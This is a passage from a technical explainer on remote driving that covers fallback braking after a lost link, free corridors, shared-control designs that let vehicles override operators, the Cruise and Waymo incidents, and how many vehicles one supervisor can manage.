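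| Follower's reaction time | Firm braking, sudden braking model | Firm braking, intelligent driver model | Half braking, sudden braking model | Half braking, intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 73% | 19% | 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 86% | 37% | 83% |

In the sudden braking model, if both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap as long as the distance it covers during the reaction time. At 50 km/h and a reaction time of two seconds, that is 28 metres. The 49 per cent figure therefore means, roughly, that half the scenes had a follower less than two seconds behind.

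If the front vehicle brakes half as hard, the follower needs a gap of only about 7 metres, because the front vehicle is still moving while the follower reacts. But the front vehicle's stopping distance doubles from 28 metres to 57, so gentler braking reduces the risk of being hit from behind while increasing the risk of hitting something ahead. The simulation does not measure the risk of hitting something ahead, because it includes nothing in front of the front vehicle.

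These percentages are shares of scenes, not crash frequencies, because they don't account for how often connections fail or how often someone is following when one does. Consecutive frames of the same two vehicles count as separate scenes, so the 186,000 scenes come from far fewer encounters. For example, all 63 scenes that ended in a collision with firm braking and a reaction time of zero came from a single pair of vehicles.

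All the scenes come from one straight stretch of road. The simulation leaves out slopes and slippery surfaces, and the driver behind can neither swerve nor rely on automatic emergency braking. These simplifications exaggerate the danger in some ways and understate it in others. Brettin and colleagues present the study as a plausibility check, and it works well as one.

The results also depend heavily on the reaction time. The two-second figure comes from a study that describes it as long enough for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers to react, so many would react sooner. Exponent's report for Cruise cites research in which most drivers responded within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead. At that reaction time, the shares fall to 27 and 47 per cent under firm braking, and to 6 and 7 per cent under braking half as hard.

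If a vehicle brakes because it has lost its connection, drivers behind it get no warning before the brake lights come on. They can expect sudden braking in fog or near a child at the kerb, but nobody outside the car can tell that its radio link has failed.

Automotive engineers assume that front and rear impacts can cause injury above a threshold between 4 and 10 km/h, and these collisions could happen at up to 50 km/h. A following lorry would make the injuries worse. If the remotely driven car is empty, it has no passengers to injure, but the impact could still hurt the driver behind or push the car onto a pavement. Brettin and colleagues classify the fallback as a flaw in the specification, because the car does what its designers told it to do.

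*Software may cause unexpected braking* (Vehicle Safety Recalls, 2024) lists a Cruise recall of 1,194 vehicles whose software might make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Smart Cities Dive reports that the investigation leading to the recall included an analysis of 7,632 hard-braking events. These events do not show how often a connection failure would lead to a crash, because the cause was software rather than a lost connection.

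### Emergency braking and driver assistance

Brettin and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the automatic emergency braking and lane keeping already in many cars cannot take over when the link fails. Automatic emergency braking may reduce the harm from an imminent collision without preventing it, and can itself be hazardous if triggered when no collision is imminent. Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which belong to SAE Levels 1 and 2, require a driver to watch both the road and the system, which a remote driver cannot do without a connection.

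This argument is strongest at higher speeds. Braking gently from 50 km/h, at half the firm rate, takes about eight seconds and 57 metres. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car that braked in a straight line would end up about 8 metres off its course. The car must therefore steer itself for those eight seconds, with nobody watching for errors.

In the freight yard, the tractor stops from 15 km/h in 1.4 seconds and 2.9 metres once the brakes are on. If it braked in a straight line on a bend with a 15-metre radius, it would end up about 30 centimetres off course. A driver following at the same speed, with the same brakes and a two-second reaction time, would need a gap of just over 8 metres. A site manager can require that gap, but nobody can enforce it on a public street. A collision at 15 km/h could still injure someone, since engineers begin to assume injury in a range of speeds that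 includes 6 km/h.

Automatic emergency braking alone would still be inadequate in the yard, because it acts only when it detects an obstacle. If the link failed while the lane was clear, the tractor would keep rolling. On a slow site with enforced gaps and no dangerous stopping places, it would be enough to have a timer that applies the brakes when commands stop and sensors that brake harder if someone is in the way. This is compatible with the findings of Brettin and colleagues, who studied public urban roads. The site needs a more capable fallback if visitors cycle close behind the tractors or if the lane crosses a railway siding.

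Baumann and colleagues left open whether emergency braking is enough after a lost connection, particularly on motorways, and whether remote driving needs a speed limit for this reason. They added that if the highest acceptable speed is too low for a road, it may be wrong to allow remote driving there.

### The free corridor

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich found a way for the remote operator to prepare for a lost connection. Software marks on the operator's video the area the vehicle would pass through if it began emergency braking now, which Tang Chen (2015), in *Methods for Improving the Control of Teleoperated Vehicles*, calls the "free corridor". The operator has to keep this corridor free of obstacles at all times, because nobody can predict when the connection will fail. If it does, the vehicle brakes along the corridor.

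The corridor must be at least as long as the distance the vehicle travels between losing the connection and stopping. That is about 4.1 metres for the tractor at 15 km/h, with the same timer and brakes as before, and about 20 metres for a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s². Tang Chen tested the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and found that it could bring the vehicle to a safe state after a lost connection. The method's advantage is that the vehicle does not need to recognise obstacles, because a person has already judged the path to be clear.

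The operator's judgement that the corridor is clear can go out of date before the vehicle stops. The tractor needs 1.7 seconds to detect the failure and come to rest, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.5 metres in that time. A loader standing two metres to the side could therefore walk into the corridor and be hit. The operator's picture is also slightly delayed, and it does not show anyone hidden behind a trailer. To allow for this, the operator would have to keep 2.5 metres clear on both sides and slow down at every trailer, which would leave little of the yard usable at normal speed.

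Brettin and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that the length of the corridor is also difficult to choose. A long corridor allows gentle braking, but the operator may be unable to keep it clear among parked cars or on a winding road, or may have to drive unreasonably slowly. A short corridor forces the vehicle to brake hard, which again risks a collision from behind. In either case, the vehicle needs some ability to steer itself along the corridor.

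A later design by Brecht and Diermeyer, described in the 2026 paper, estimates whether moving objects will enter the planned path from the side and slows the vehicle if necessary. This partly addresses the weakness, but it requires the vehicle to detect and predict moving objects, which the free corridor was meant to make unnecessary. Neither design helps when no sensor can detect a person.

### Remote operation only where the vehicle can stop by itself

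In their 2026 paper, Brettin and colleagues propose that both remote driving and remote assistance be allowed only where the vehicle can still complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. Companies now usually choose where to offer remote driving based on network coverage.

Their main example is a car that a remote operator guides through a construction site. If the connection fails halfway through, the car depends on its automated driving system, which had asked for help because the site was outside its operational design domain. The system's designers never showed that it could work there.

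Redefining the operational design domain (ODD) does not remove this paradox. If the construction site is inside the ODD, the automated driving system (ADS) should be able to drive through it, and there is little reason to call the operator. If the site is outside, the operator is driving with no proven backup. The ADS might still stop the car safely, since recognising a worker may be much easier than following temporary lane markings. But nobody has shown that it will, and Brettin and colleagues call the result an "undefined state".

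They propose a dedicated system whose only task is to bring the vehicle to an acceptable stop. It would be tested for its own range of conditions, which could be wider than that of the ADS because stopping is a narrower task than driving. At the construction site, this system would have to detect the workers and the traffic behind and find enough clear space to stop, but it would not need to understand a worker's hand signals or find the way out.

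Suppose the operator is guiding the car at 20 km/h. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the car needs about 12 metres to stop gently at 1.5 m/s², or 7 metres at 3 m/s². If only nine metres are clear and someone is close behind, the gentle stop is too long and the harder one risks a collision from behind, so the operator has to slow down before going further. If dust is too thick for the sensors to detect workers, the car should not enter it, however good the network is.

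The rule also applies to weather. In another of the paper's examples, an ADS can drive on a certain road when it is dry, the remote system can also cope with rain, and neither can cope with snow. An authority might then permit the vehicle in summer but not in winter. The vehicle has to detect that it is approaching the limit of its permitted conditions early enough to stop safely. If it misses the change, it may keep driving normally with no reliable fallback.

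In Britain, BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1886, 2023) called for "on-board self-driving capabilities" in remotely operated vehicles, even those not meant to drive themselves continuously. At the least, the vehicle had to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre safely when the link degraded or failed. According to Brettin and colleagues, the guidance also warned that braking straight ahead would probably not be low-risk in many traffic situations, and called the problem an area of research and development. BSI withdrew this edition in September 2024 and has since published a second. Germany's remote-driving regulation also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre but does not specify in detail how it must work.

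Under the proposal, the radio link no longer has to meet the reliability standards for safety-critical car parts. This helps because it would be very hard to prove that a public network meets them. A poor link would then cause more stops, and the fleet operator could treat it mainly as a service-quality problem.

The drawback is that somebody has to build the stopping system, which Brettin and colleagues acknowledge would amount to Level 4 automation, since no driver is available to take over if it fails. Many companies turn to remote driving because they lack such automation. Whatever made the construction site difficult for the ADS, and so put it outside the ODD, may also make stopping there difficult. The paper offers an argument with examples but no vehicle tests. One of its authors works for Vay, so the argument at least comes partly from inside the remote-driving industry.

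They allow for exceptions where not driving could be worse, such as in natural disasters and war zones, which would include Ukraine's ground robots. On a private site where vehicles move slowly, the stopping system could be much simpler than a Level 4 system for city streets, because the site manager can exclude many difficult cases.

### When the fallback injures someone

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Koopman (2024), reconstructs the next nine seconds from the investigation Cruise commissioned.

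| Time after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded state, and it begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

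The car dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk by getting the vehicle out of traffic. She survived with serious injuries.

A fallback can cause an injury if it is based on a wrong assessment of the situation, as happened when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while its connection was working. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Because the software registered a side impact, the car pulled over instead of staying still. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

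Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The degraded states did limit the harm. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). But the state it entered required a gradual stop, so the car took another three seconds to halt.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because they might pull over when they should have stayed still, which could increase the risk of injury (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023).

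Koopman argues that after a collision, a vehicle should wait briefly for remote help and should not move until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. A vehicle without a connection cannot get that help, so after hitting anything it cannot identify, it should stay where it is until a person arrives. This may block a street, and Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

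### Waiting and recovery

The vehicle's brake lights and hazard lights should come on as soon as it starts to slow, because following drivers can't react until they see a cue. The vehicle cannot report its position without a connection, so the control room needs its own timer and a record of the vehicle's last known position. Staff can then set out without waiting for a passer-by to call.

Support staff may take a while to arrive. Cruise's took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the San Francisco crash, well beyond the four and a half minutes at which pulling over became the better choice in the earlier example. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and used the car's connection to ask remote staff to keep it still. Without that connection, they would have needed another way to make sure the car could not move, such as an exterior switch.

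When the link returns, commands sent before the failure may still be waiting in the network, and the vehicle has to discard them. If the gap was short and the vehicle is still slowing down, it may be safer for the operator to drive on than to stop in front of a lorry. Once the vehicle has stopped, a restored link alone is not enough reason to move. A mechanic may be crouching in front of the tractor to find out why it stopped, or a loader may have started to climb over the trailer coupling.

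The remote operator should look all around the vehicle and then send a new command to start. If the cameras leave a blind spot big enough to hide a person, somebody on the site has to check it first. Until then, the vehicle should reject any command to move, even if the operator is sure the lane is clear.

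## When the operator and the vehicle disagree

An operator who tells a stopped tractor to drive on may well be right that the lane is clear. The laser scanner may have registered steam from a drain as something solid, which the operator can recognise on the screen at once. But the scanner may instead have detected a crouching mechanic who is out of the cameras' view. The tractor receives the same command in both cases, so its designers have to decide in advance how much weight to give it against the sensor readings.

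### Warning, braking, correcting and blending

The mildest design only warns the operator. Software uses the current speed and steering angle to work out the ground the vehicle will cover before it can stop, checks that ground for obstacles, and marks any danger on the operator's screen. *How direct control enables safer teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Rosenzweig, 2021) describes a display with two markings. The farther one shows where the operator has to start braking, allowing for video delay and human reaction time, and the nearer one shows where the vehicle will brake by itself. For the tractor at 15 km/h, with the delays and brakes assumed earlier, the markings would be 10.2 and 4.1 metres ahead. A warning alone comes too late for someone who steps out less than 10.2 metres ahead, and it doesn't reach the operator if the link has failed.

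A stronger design lets the vehicle override the operator's pedal. Each time a command arrives, the vehicle predicts its path and brakes if an obstacle lies within its stopping distance. The operator still steers. In the system Rosenzweig describes, the vehicle also keeps control of the brake after stopping, for as long as the obstacle is close. Rosenzweig founded Ottopia, a company that sells remote driving systems, and considers this kind of protection essential because it doesn't depend on the operator's skill.

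A veto has to allow for what the operator might do next. In *Uncoupled Shared Control Designs for Teleoperation of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, Schimpe (2023) built one that calculates, 20 times a second, 17 ways the operator could steer over the next two seconds. It then limits the speed so that the vehicle could stop in time even if the operator chose the most dangerous one. The vehicle therefore slows near obstacles it would have passed safely on its current course.

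In a correction design, the vehicle may change the steering as well as the speed, but by as little as possible. Suppose the operator commands a speed v_o and a steering angle δ_o. The software finds the commands that would not cause a collision and, from these, picks the speed v and angle δ with the smallest value of

D = (v − v_o)² + k·(δ − δ_o)²

where k sets how heavily a change of steering counts against a change of speed. If the operator's own command is safe, D is zero and the vehicle carries it out unchanged. If no command is safe, the vehicle brakes.

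For example, the operator is driving the tractor straight at 4 m/s, and the corner of a pallet sticks into its path 3.5 metres ahead. With the same brakes, response time and one-metre margin as before, the tractor can safely go straight on at no more than 3.1 m/s. It could also keep its speed and just clear the pallet by turning the wheels 6 degrees to the left. Slowing down gives a D of about 0.8. If k is 0.04, steering gives a D of 1.4, so the tractor slows down. If the operator keeps pressing the accelerator, the tractor still continues to slow and stops a metre short of the pallet. If k is 0.01, steering gives a D of only 0.4, so the tractor swerves. If a loader is walking on the left, the left turn is no longer a safe command, and the tractor slows down whatever the value of k.

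Schimpe simulated a similar conflict, in which an operator tried to drive a full-size car at 5 m/s in a straight line past five obstacles. With the veto, the car slowed to 3.8 m/s and then 2.3 m/s beside obstacles it would have missed anyway, and stopped at the fourth, which was in its way. With correction of both speed and steering, the car kept to 5 m/s and steered round the fourth obstacle. It stopped at the fifth, because going round it would have taken the car much further from the operator's course.

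Blending mixes the operator's command u_o with the command u_a that the software would have chosen:

u = (1 − λ)·u_o + λ·u_a

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and usually rises with the danger, so the software takes over gradually. Schimpe found that most research designs for sharing the steering work this way. But the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the operator steers 10 degrees left to pass a post and the software steers 10 degrees right, a λ of 0.5 sends the vehicle straight into the post. A blended command therefore needs its own collision check before it reaches the wheels.

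### Early experiments

The signal delay between Earth and the Moon, which had troubled drivers of the Stanford Cart, also led engineers to try letting the vehicle overrule the operator. In *Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers*, Krotkov, Simmons and colleagues (1996) gave a rover an onboard system that replaced the driver's commands in hazardous places. They compared untrained drivers with and without this safeguard, mainly to learn what later operator displays would need. They also made the onboard controller 18 times faster and the rover's tracking of its own position twice as accurate.

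The rover covered 10 kilometres in a field trial, and Krotkov and colleagues report that the safeguarding was effective even with malicious drivers. This is a demanding test because most protection relies on an operator who is at least trying to avoid a crash. But a rover's hazards are rocks and slopes, which don't move into its path as people can.

The following year, Krotkov, Hebert and colleagues (1997), in *Field Trials of a Prototype Lunar Rover under Multi-Sensor Safeguarded Teleoperation Control*, added a laser scanner that covered the ground one metre ahead four times a second. The scanner missed no obstacles and gave few false alarms, but the whole system still had 0.8 failures per kilometre, or about 34 in all, as it guided the rover over 43 kilometres of Moon-like terrain.

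Around the time these rovers gave way to indoor robots, researchers began to measure how sharing control affects the operator. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) describes an experiment by Crandall and Michael Goodrich in which four people used a joystick to drive a robot around the top floor of a university building. They drove once under direct control and once with software that used sonar to help them navigate. While driving, they answered arithmetic problems on the same screen, with five seconds for each.

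| Average of four drivers | Direct control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Speed round the course, as a share of the fastest possible | 63% | 85% |
| Share of time spent on arithmetic | 38% | 57% |
| Problems attempted per minute | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Problems answered correctly | 74% | 83% |

The fastest possible run took 170 seconds, so the averages correspond to roughly 270 seconds under direct control and 200 under shared control. All four drivers were faster under shared control and preferred it. Their joystick movements were smoother, which Crandall took as a sign of lower workload. But four people is a very small sample, and the results do not include a count of collisions.

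A larger experiment found that driving assistance made people slower. In *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System* (2011), Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues tested a robot that carries a screen and camera round an office so that an absent colleague can attend meetings. Its drivers had been embarrassed when they bumped into things in front of their co-workers. The team gave the robot a system, based on the dynamic window approach, that corrected the driver's commands. It simulated each command and, if the simulation ended in a collision, looked for the most similar safe command within 20 degrees of the driver's direction. If it found none, the robot stayed where it was.

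Twenty-four volunteers, none of them roboticists, remotely drove a robot around tables, chairs and whiteboards from their homes or offices, once with assistance and once without. Assistance cut the average number of collisions from 3.46 to 1.08 but increased the average run time from 135 seconds to 199. Part of the extra time came from stalls, when the robot detected obstacles and did not move. After 30 seconds without progress, an experimenter moved it by hand. Excluding these 30-second waits reduces the average delay from 64 seconds to 38, which implies nearly one such stall per assisted run. The robot's laser partly explains the remaining collisions, because it scanned a single horizontal plane and could miss tabletops and feet.

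When Takayama and colleagues added the drivers' spatial ability, gaming experience and sense of control over events to the analysis, assistance no longer had a statistically significant effect on time or collisions. This is puzzling, because every volunteer drove the same course with and without assistance, so differences between people should largely cancel out. Comparing each driver's two runs gives a result that is easier to interpret: driving was safer with assistance but faster under direct control.

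Crandall's drivers may have gained speed because the software could drive while they were busy with arithmetic. Takayama's volunteers could give the course their full attention, so they had less to gain from the software. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different robots and software.

### Tests with cars and model cars

Schimpe's designs are for road vehicles, although the main experiment used a model car at one-tenth scale. Thirty-two people drove it from a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and a screen, around a tight 30-metre circuit lined with foam cubes. A varying delay of up to 180 milliseconds made mistakes more likely. Each person drove for five minutes in each of three modes, trying to cover as much distance as possible. Every collision or departure from the track took 30 metres off their distance.

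| | Direct control | Vehicle can brake | Vehicle can brake and steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, all drivers | 43 | 6 | 20 |
| Average distance covered | 338 m | 293 m | 265 m |
| Average score after penalties | 297 m | 291 m | 244 m |
| Average rating for controllability (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The drop in collisions is much too large to come from driving less. Under direct control, the drivers had one collision about every 250 metres, compared with every 1,560 metres when the vehicle could brake for them. Once the penalties were taken off, they lost almost nothing by letting the vehicle brake, and 23 of the 32 preferred this version to the one that also steered.

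Steering corrections did worse because the software had the positions of the cubes but not the edges of the track. It sometimes steered to the wrong side of a cube and took the car off the circuit, on average 0.78 times per drive. Drivers found small corrections helpful at low speed, but larger ones at higher speed unsettled the car and interfered with what they were trying to do.

In theory, neither design should have allowed any collisions. Schimpe attributes the ones that happened to delays in the car's motors and to a laser scanner that misjudged a cube's size when only one side was visible. Drivers also knew that hitting foam with a model car would hurt nobody, and the scoring encouraged them to race. With a real car they would probably have been more careful, so the benefit might be smaller.

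Steering corrections have worked better in other studies. Schimpe cites a study by Anderson in which 20 people remotely drove a full-size vehicle around fixed obstacles, with software that blended its steering with theirs as the threat grew. Collisions fell from 0.41 per run to 0.11, and the performance score rose by a factor of 1.4. The course had no dead ends, which steering alone could not have handled. In *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles*, Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti (2021) limit how far the software may alter the steering, so that the car still goes roughly where the operator points it. They tested this in a simulator with moving obstacles and delay.

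The operator and vehicle can also settle a disagreement before the vehicle moves. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) describes systems in which the operator clicks points on a map or video image, the vehicle checks the resulting path, and the operator then releases it. If the vehicle rejects the path, the operator can draw another while the vehicle is stationary. In the paper's experiment, seven experts drove a model car by setting a path first and the speed afterwards. They preferred this to steering with a wheel, but it took longer. No one hit anything with either method, so the experiment could not show which is safer.

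### Slow progress, ignored commands and false alarms

The results above show fleet operators that protection can reduce a vehicle's performance. Assistance made the telepresence robot's run take nearly 50 per cent longer and reduced the model car's distance by 13 per cent when it could only brake. Takayama and colleagues conclude that drivers should be able to choose assistance where accuracy matters more than time, such as in a crowded room. A freight yard has crowded places and empty ones, so a single setting for the whole site would be either slow or risky.

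Being overruled can also confuse the operator. Several of Schimpe's drivers found it hard to predict when the car would intervene, and some found this stressful. Remote driving makes the problem worse, because the operator can't at first tell a blocked command from a late one. An operator who gets no response may press harder on the accelerator. When the obstacle moves away, the vehicle responds to the pedal and surges forward. Schimpe's drivers complained about the car speeding up again by itself, especially in bends. A simple remedy is to require the operator to release the pedal and press it again whenever the vehicle has stopped itself.

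The operator also needs to know why the vehicle stopped. In Schimpe's experiment, the screen showed the car's predicted path in colour, and most drivers found this helpful. Some wanted the screen to show whether the car was about to slow down or stop completely. For the tractor, the screen could outline the object that triggered the brakes, so that the operator knows where to look.

False alarms do the most lasting damage because they give people a reason to switch the protection off. Suppose the tractor stops for ten obstacles in a shift, nine of them are harmless, and each stop takes two minutes. A driver who turns the protection off in the morning avoids 18 minutes of needless stops, and on most days nothing bad happens. On the telepresence robot, the driver could do this just by unticking a box on the screen. An unprotected robot in an office might dent a bin, but the tractor in the yard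 might hit the tenth obstacle, which could be a person.

### Pushing past a false obstacle

A better arrangement lets the operator override one detection while the rest of the protection stays on. Without an override, the veto that Rosenzweig describes would keep the tractor stopped in front of a scrap of plastic until someone walked over and removed it. Operators in the Swiss trial drove over such objects, but at less than 1 km/h.

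With the link delay and reaction time assumed earlier, a vehicle moving at v m/s travels 1.75 × v metres before an operator who notices a mistake can brake. To keep that distance under half a metre, v must be below 0.29 m/s, or about 1 km/h. This is below the 1.9 km/h limit for the contact bumper in the earlier example, so a working bumper gives some protection even if the operator is wrong.

How often the operator is wrong depends on the detector and the cameras. Suppose one stop in 100 is for a real person, and the operator fails to spot that person one time in 20. Out of 2,000 stops, 20 involve a person, and in one of those the operator mistakenly clears the vehicle to move. At ten stops a day, that happens about once every 200 days. This would be unacceptable in a yard at 15 km/h. At 1 km/h, with the bumper working, the vehicle would probably knock or frighten the person rather than run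 them over, although someone lying below the bumper would still be in great danger.

The operator should therefore be able to override a detection only when the vehicle is stopped, the video is current and the cameras show the whole area in front of and underneath it. The override should apply to one object and expire once the vehicle has passed it. It should work only while the operator holds down a control, so that letting go or losing the link stops the vehicle. The vehicle should still respond to all other detections, since someone may walk up while the tractor is crawling over the plastic.

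The vehicle should save the pictures and sensor readings from before and after the override, along with the time, delay, speed, operator's name and reason given. Engineers can use these records to find what the detector keeps getting wrong. Investigators can use them to establish whether the protection was active, which the reports on Tesla's collisions left unclear.

The vehicle should reject some commands at any speed. If its sensors identify a person, rather than an unidentified object, a remote operator should not be able to dismiss the detection. Someone on site should check first and release the vehicle from there. For the reasons given earlier, the vehicle should also reject commands to move after an impact and any out-of-date command.

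### Who should have the last word

People who favour human authority point out that a vehicle's protection is only as good as its sensors. Schimpe acknowledges that correction designs assume working perception and fully reliable software, and that some researchers instead see shared control as a way for the person to make up for the machine's failures. On this view, a system that can overrule the operator is most dangerous when it is faulty. For example, a tractor might detect an obstacle that isn't there and swerve towards a person the operator can see.

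An experiment on switching control gives this argument some support. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework for controlling a remotely operating mobile robot*, had volunteers guide a simulated robot through a maze. In one stretch the robot's laser gave false readings, and in another the volunteers had to compare pictures of rotated objects while driving. They used only the joystick, only the robot's own navigation, or both with the freedom to switch between them. From the usable results of 23 people, the team concluded that the freedom to switch could outperform either mode alone. So people can sometimes recognise when the machine is doing badly and take over. But nobody in the maze could be hurt, and a poor decision could only waste time.

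Defenders of protection that nobody can disable reply that the operator is also unreliable, and in the worst case hostile. An ordinary operator may be tired or looking at a frozen video feed. Krotkov's malicious drivers were part of a test, but someone with a stolen password could take control of a yard full of tractors. Anyone who gets into the control room could also turn off any protection that has an off switch there.

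The two arguments conflict less if stopping and moving have different rules. Either the operator or the onboard software should be able to stop the vehicle, and it should move at normal speed only when both allow it. Schimpe regards an emergency stop button for the operator as the minimum requirement for any design in which software can alter commands. The button would let the operator stop the tractor that swerves towards someone, provided the operator notices in time and the link works. A needless stop is usually less harmful than a needless swerve, which is a reason to prefer a brake veto to steering corrections near people.

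Where the law treats a remote operator as the driver, as in Switzerland, it also seems unfair to hold that person responsible when the vehicle's software overrides their commands. This objection is strong when the software steers the vehicle into something, because the operator did not choose that course. It is weaker when the software only keeps the vehicle from moving, because the operator can hardly be blamed for a collision that this prevented.

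Refusing to move is dangerous in a few places. If a false obstacle stops the tractor on a level crossing and it needs to move 12 metres to get its trailer off, an override at 1 km/h would take 43 seconds, and a train might arrive first. Keeping the tractor off the crossing until the far side is free would reduce the risk, but a false obstacle may still appear after it enters. For marked places such as this, the fleet operator could allow a faster override, perhaps with a second person's approval. Each exception gives a hostile or careless operator more opportunity to cause harm, so there should be few.

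### Wrong answers from remote assistants

A remote assistant's answer to a question can have the same effect as an override, even though the assistant does not drive the vehicle. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an American case. It is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

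On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but it didn't hit anyone.

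Four other vehicles had passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting, and one more followed it. The assistant might have inferred from the passing traffic that the bus was not signalling, but the NTSB has not explained the assistant's answer and has yet to determine the probable cause.

The car was right to stop, and it would have stayed stopped if nobody had replied. The assistant's "No" removed the reason for stopping, and the car drove on without any of the limits that would apply to pushing past a false obstacle. A more cautious design would treat "No" as one piece of evidence. The car could wait until its own cameras no longer detected flashing lights or a stop arm, or ask a second assistant if the first one's answer conflicted with what the cameras detected. As with the threshold for braking, wrongly driving on is so much worse than wrongly waiting that even a small chance that the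 signals are on justifies staying put.

Most of the known information about Waymo and school buses concerns the cars' own software. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the rules around its buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo had found a fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025, but the district reported five more incidents that month after the company said it had made the changes.

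In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA said in its filing that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and the inquiry is partly meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

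The number of them that began with an assistant's wrong answer is therefore unknown. An update that enables the car to recognise a stop arm will not help if an assistant's wrong answer can still make it drive on. Both failures look the same from outside, because the car halts and then drives past the bus. Investigators could tell which failure had occurred in the January case because they knew what the car had asked and what the assistant had replied.

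## Supervising vehicles that can look after themselves briefly

The remote assistant who responded to the Waymo car's request about the school bus did not have to watch the car beforehand or drive it afterwards. Waymo's assistants return to a shared pool after each answer and take the next request, usually from a different car. A person steering a freight tractor over a radio link cannot divide their time like this, because if they look away for three seconds at 15 km/h, the tractor travels 12.5 metres with nobody driving it.

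A tractor that meets the baseline, stopping for people and when it loses its link, can be left unwatched for a while if it is somewhere safe to stop. A late response from the operator then usually causes a delay rather than an injury. The operator checks on several vehicles, answers their requests, decides which one needs help first and sends someone out when needed. This work is less continuous than driving but can be harder in one respect, because the operator often has to judge a scene they have only just started looking at.

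### The vehicles-per-person formula

Interaction time is how long a person spends on one vehicle before it can carry on alone. The vehicle then runs unattended for its neglect time, until its performance is no longer acceptable. During that time the person can help other vehicles, one after another. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of others, and adding the first vehicle gives

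vehicles per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Roboticists call the number of vehicles one person can supervise the fan-out. To estimate it, they divide the neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can be left alone, by the time each interaction takes, then add one. Suppose each interaction takes 20 seconds. With a neglect time of 10 seconds, the estimate is 10/20 + 1, or 1.5 vehicles, so one person cannot quite manage two. If better onboard software raises the neglect time to 180 seconds, the estimate is 180/20 + 1, or 10 vehicles. Under continuous remote driving, neglect time is close to zero and the estimate is one vehicle per person.

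Shorter interactions help as much as longer neglect times. If the neglect time is 180 seconds and the interaction time is 20 seconds, either halving the interaction time to 10 seconds or doubling the neglect time to 360 seconds lets one operator supervise 19 vehicles. A clearer display that shortens interactions can therefore help as much as better driving software.

The result depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A tractor with no onboard competence becomes dangerous within a second or two if left alone. One that meets the baseline stays safe for much longer, but is useful only until it meets a fallen pallet. In the earlier example of a yard where each tractor met an immovable object about once an hour and each rescue took four minutes, the formula gives 60/4 + 1, or 16 tractors, so one person could not keep all 20 moving.

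### Queues and switching

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that each vehicle needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. Real requests come at irregular times, so the person may have nothing to do for a minute and then have three vehicles waiting.

Queueing theory has a standard model for one person supervising several vehicles, which engineers also use for a mechanic looking after several machines. The table uses this model with an average neglect time of 180 seconds and an average interaction time of 20 seconds. Both times vary at random, and the person answers requests in the order they arrive.

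| Vehicles | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts | Share of time each vehicle is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 10 s | 86% |
| 7 | 64% | 19 s | 82% |
| 10 | 83% | 40 s | 75% |

If requests from the ten vehicles were perfectly spaced, no vehicle would wait and each would work 90 per cent of the time. When requests come irregularly, each vehicle waits an average of 40 seconds for a 20-second answer, even though the supervisor is idle for a sixth of the time.

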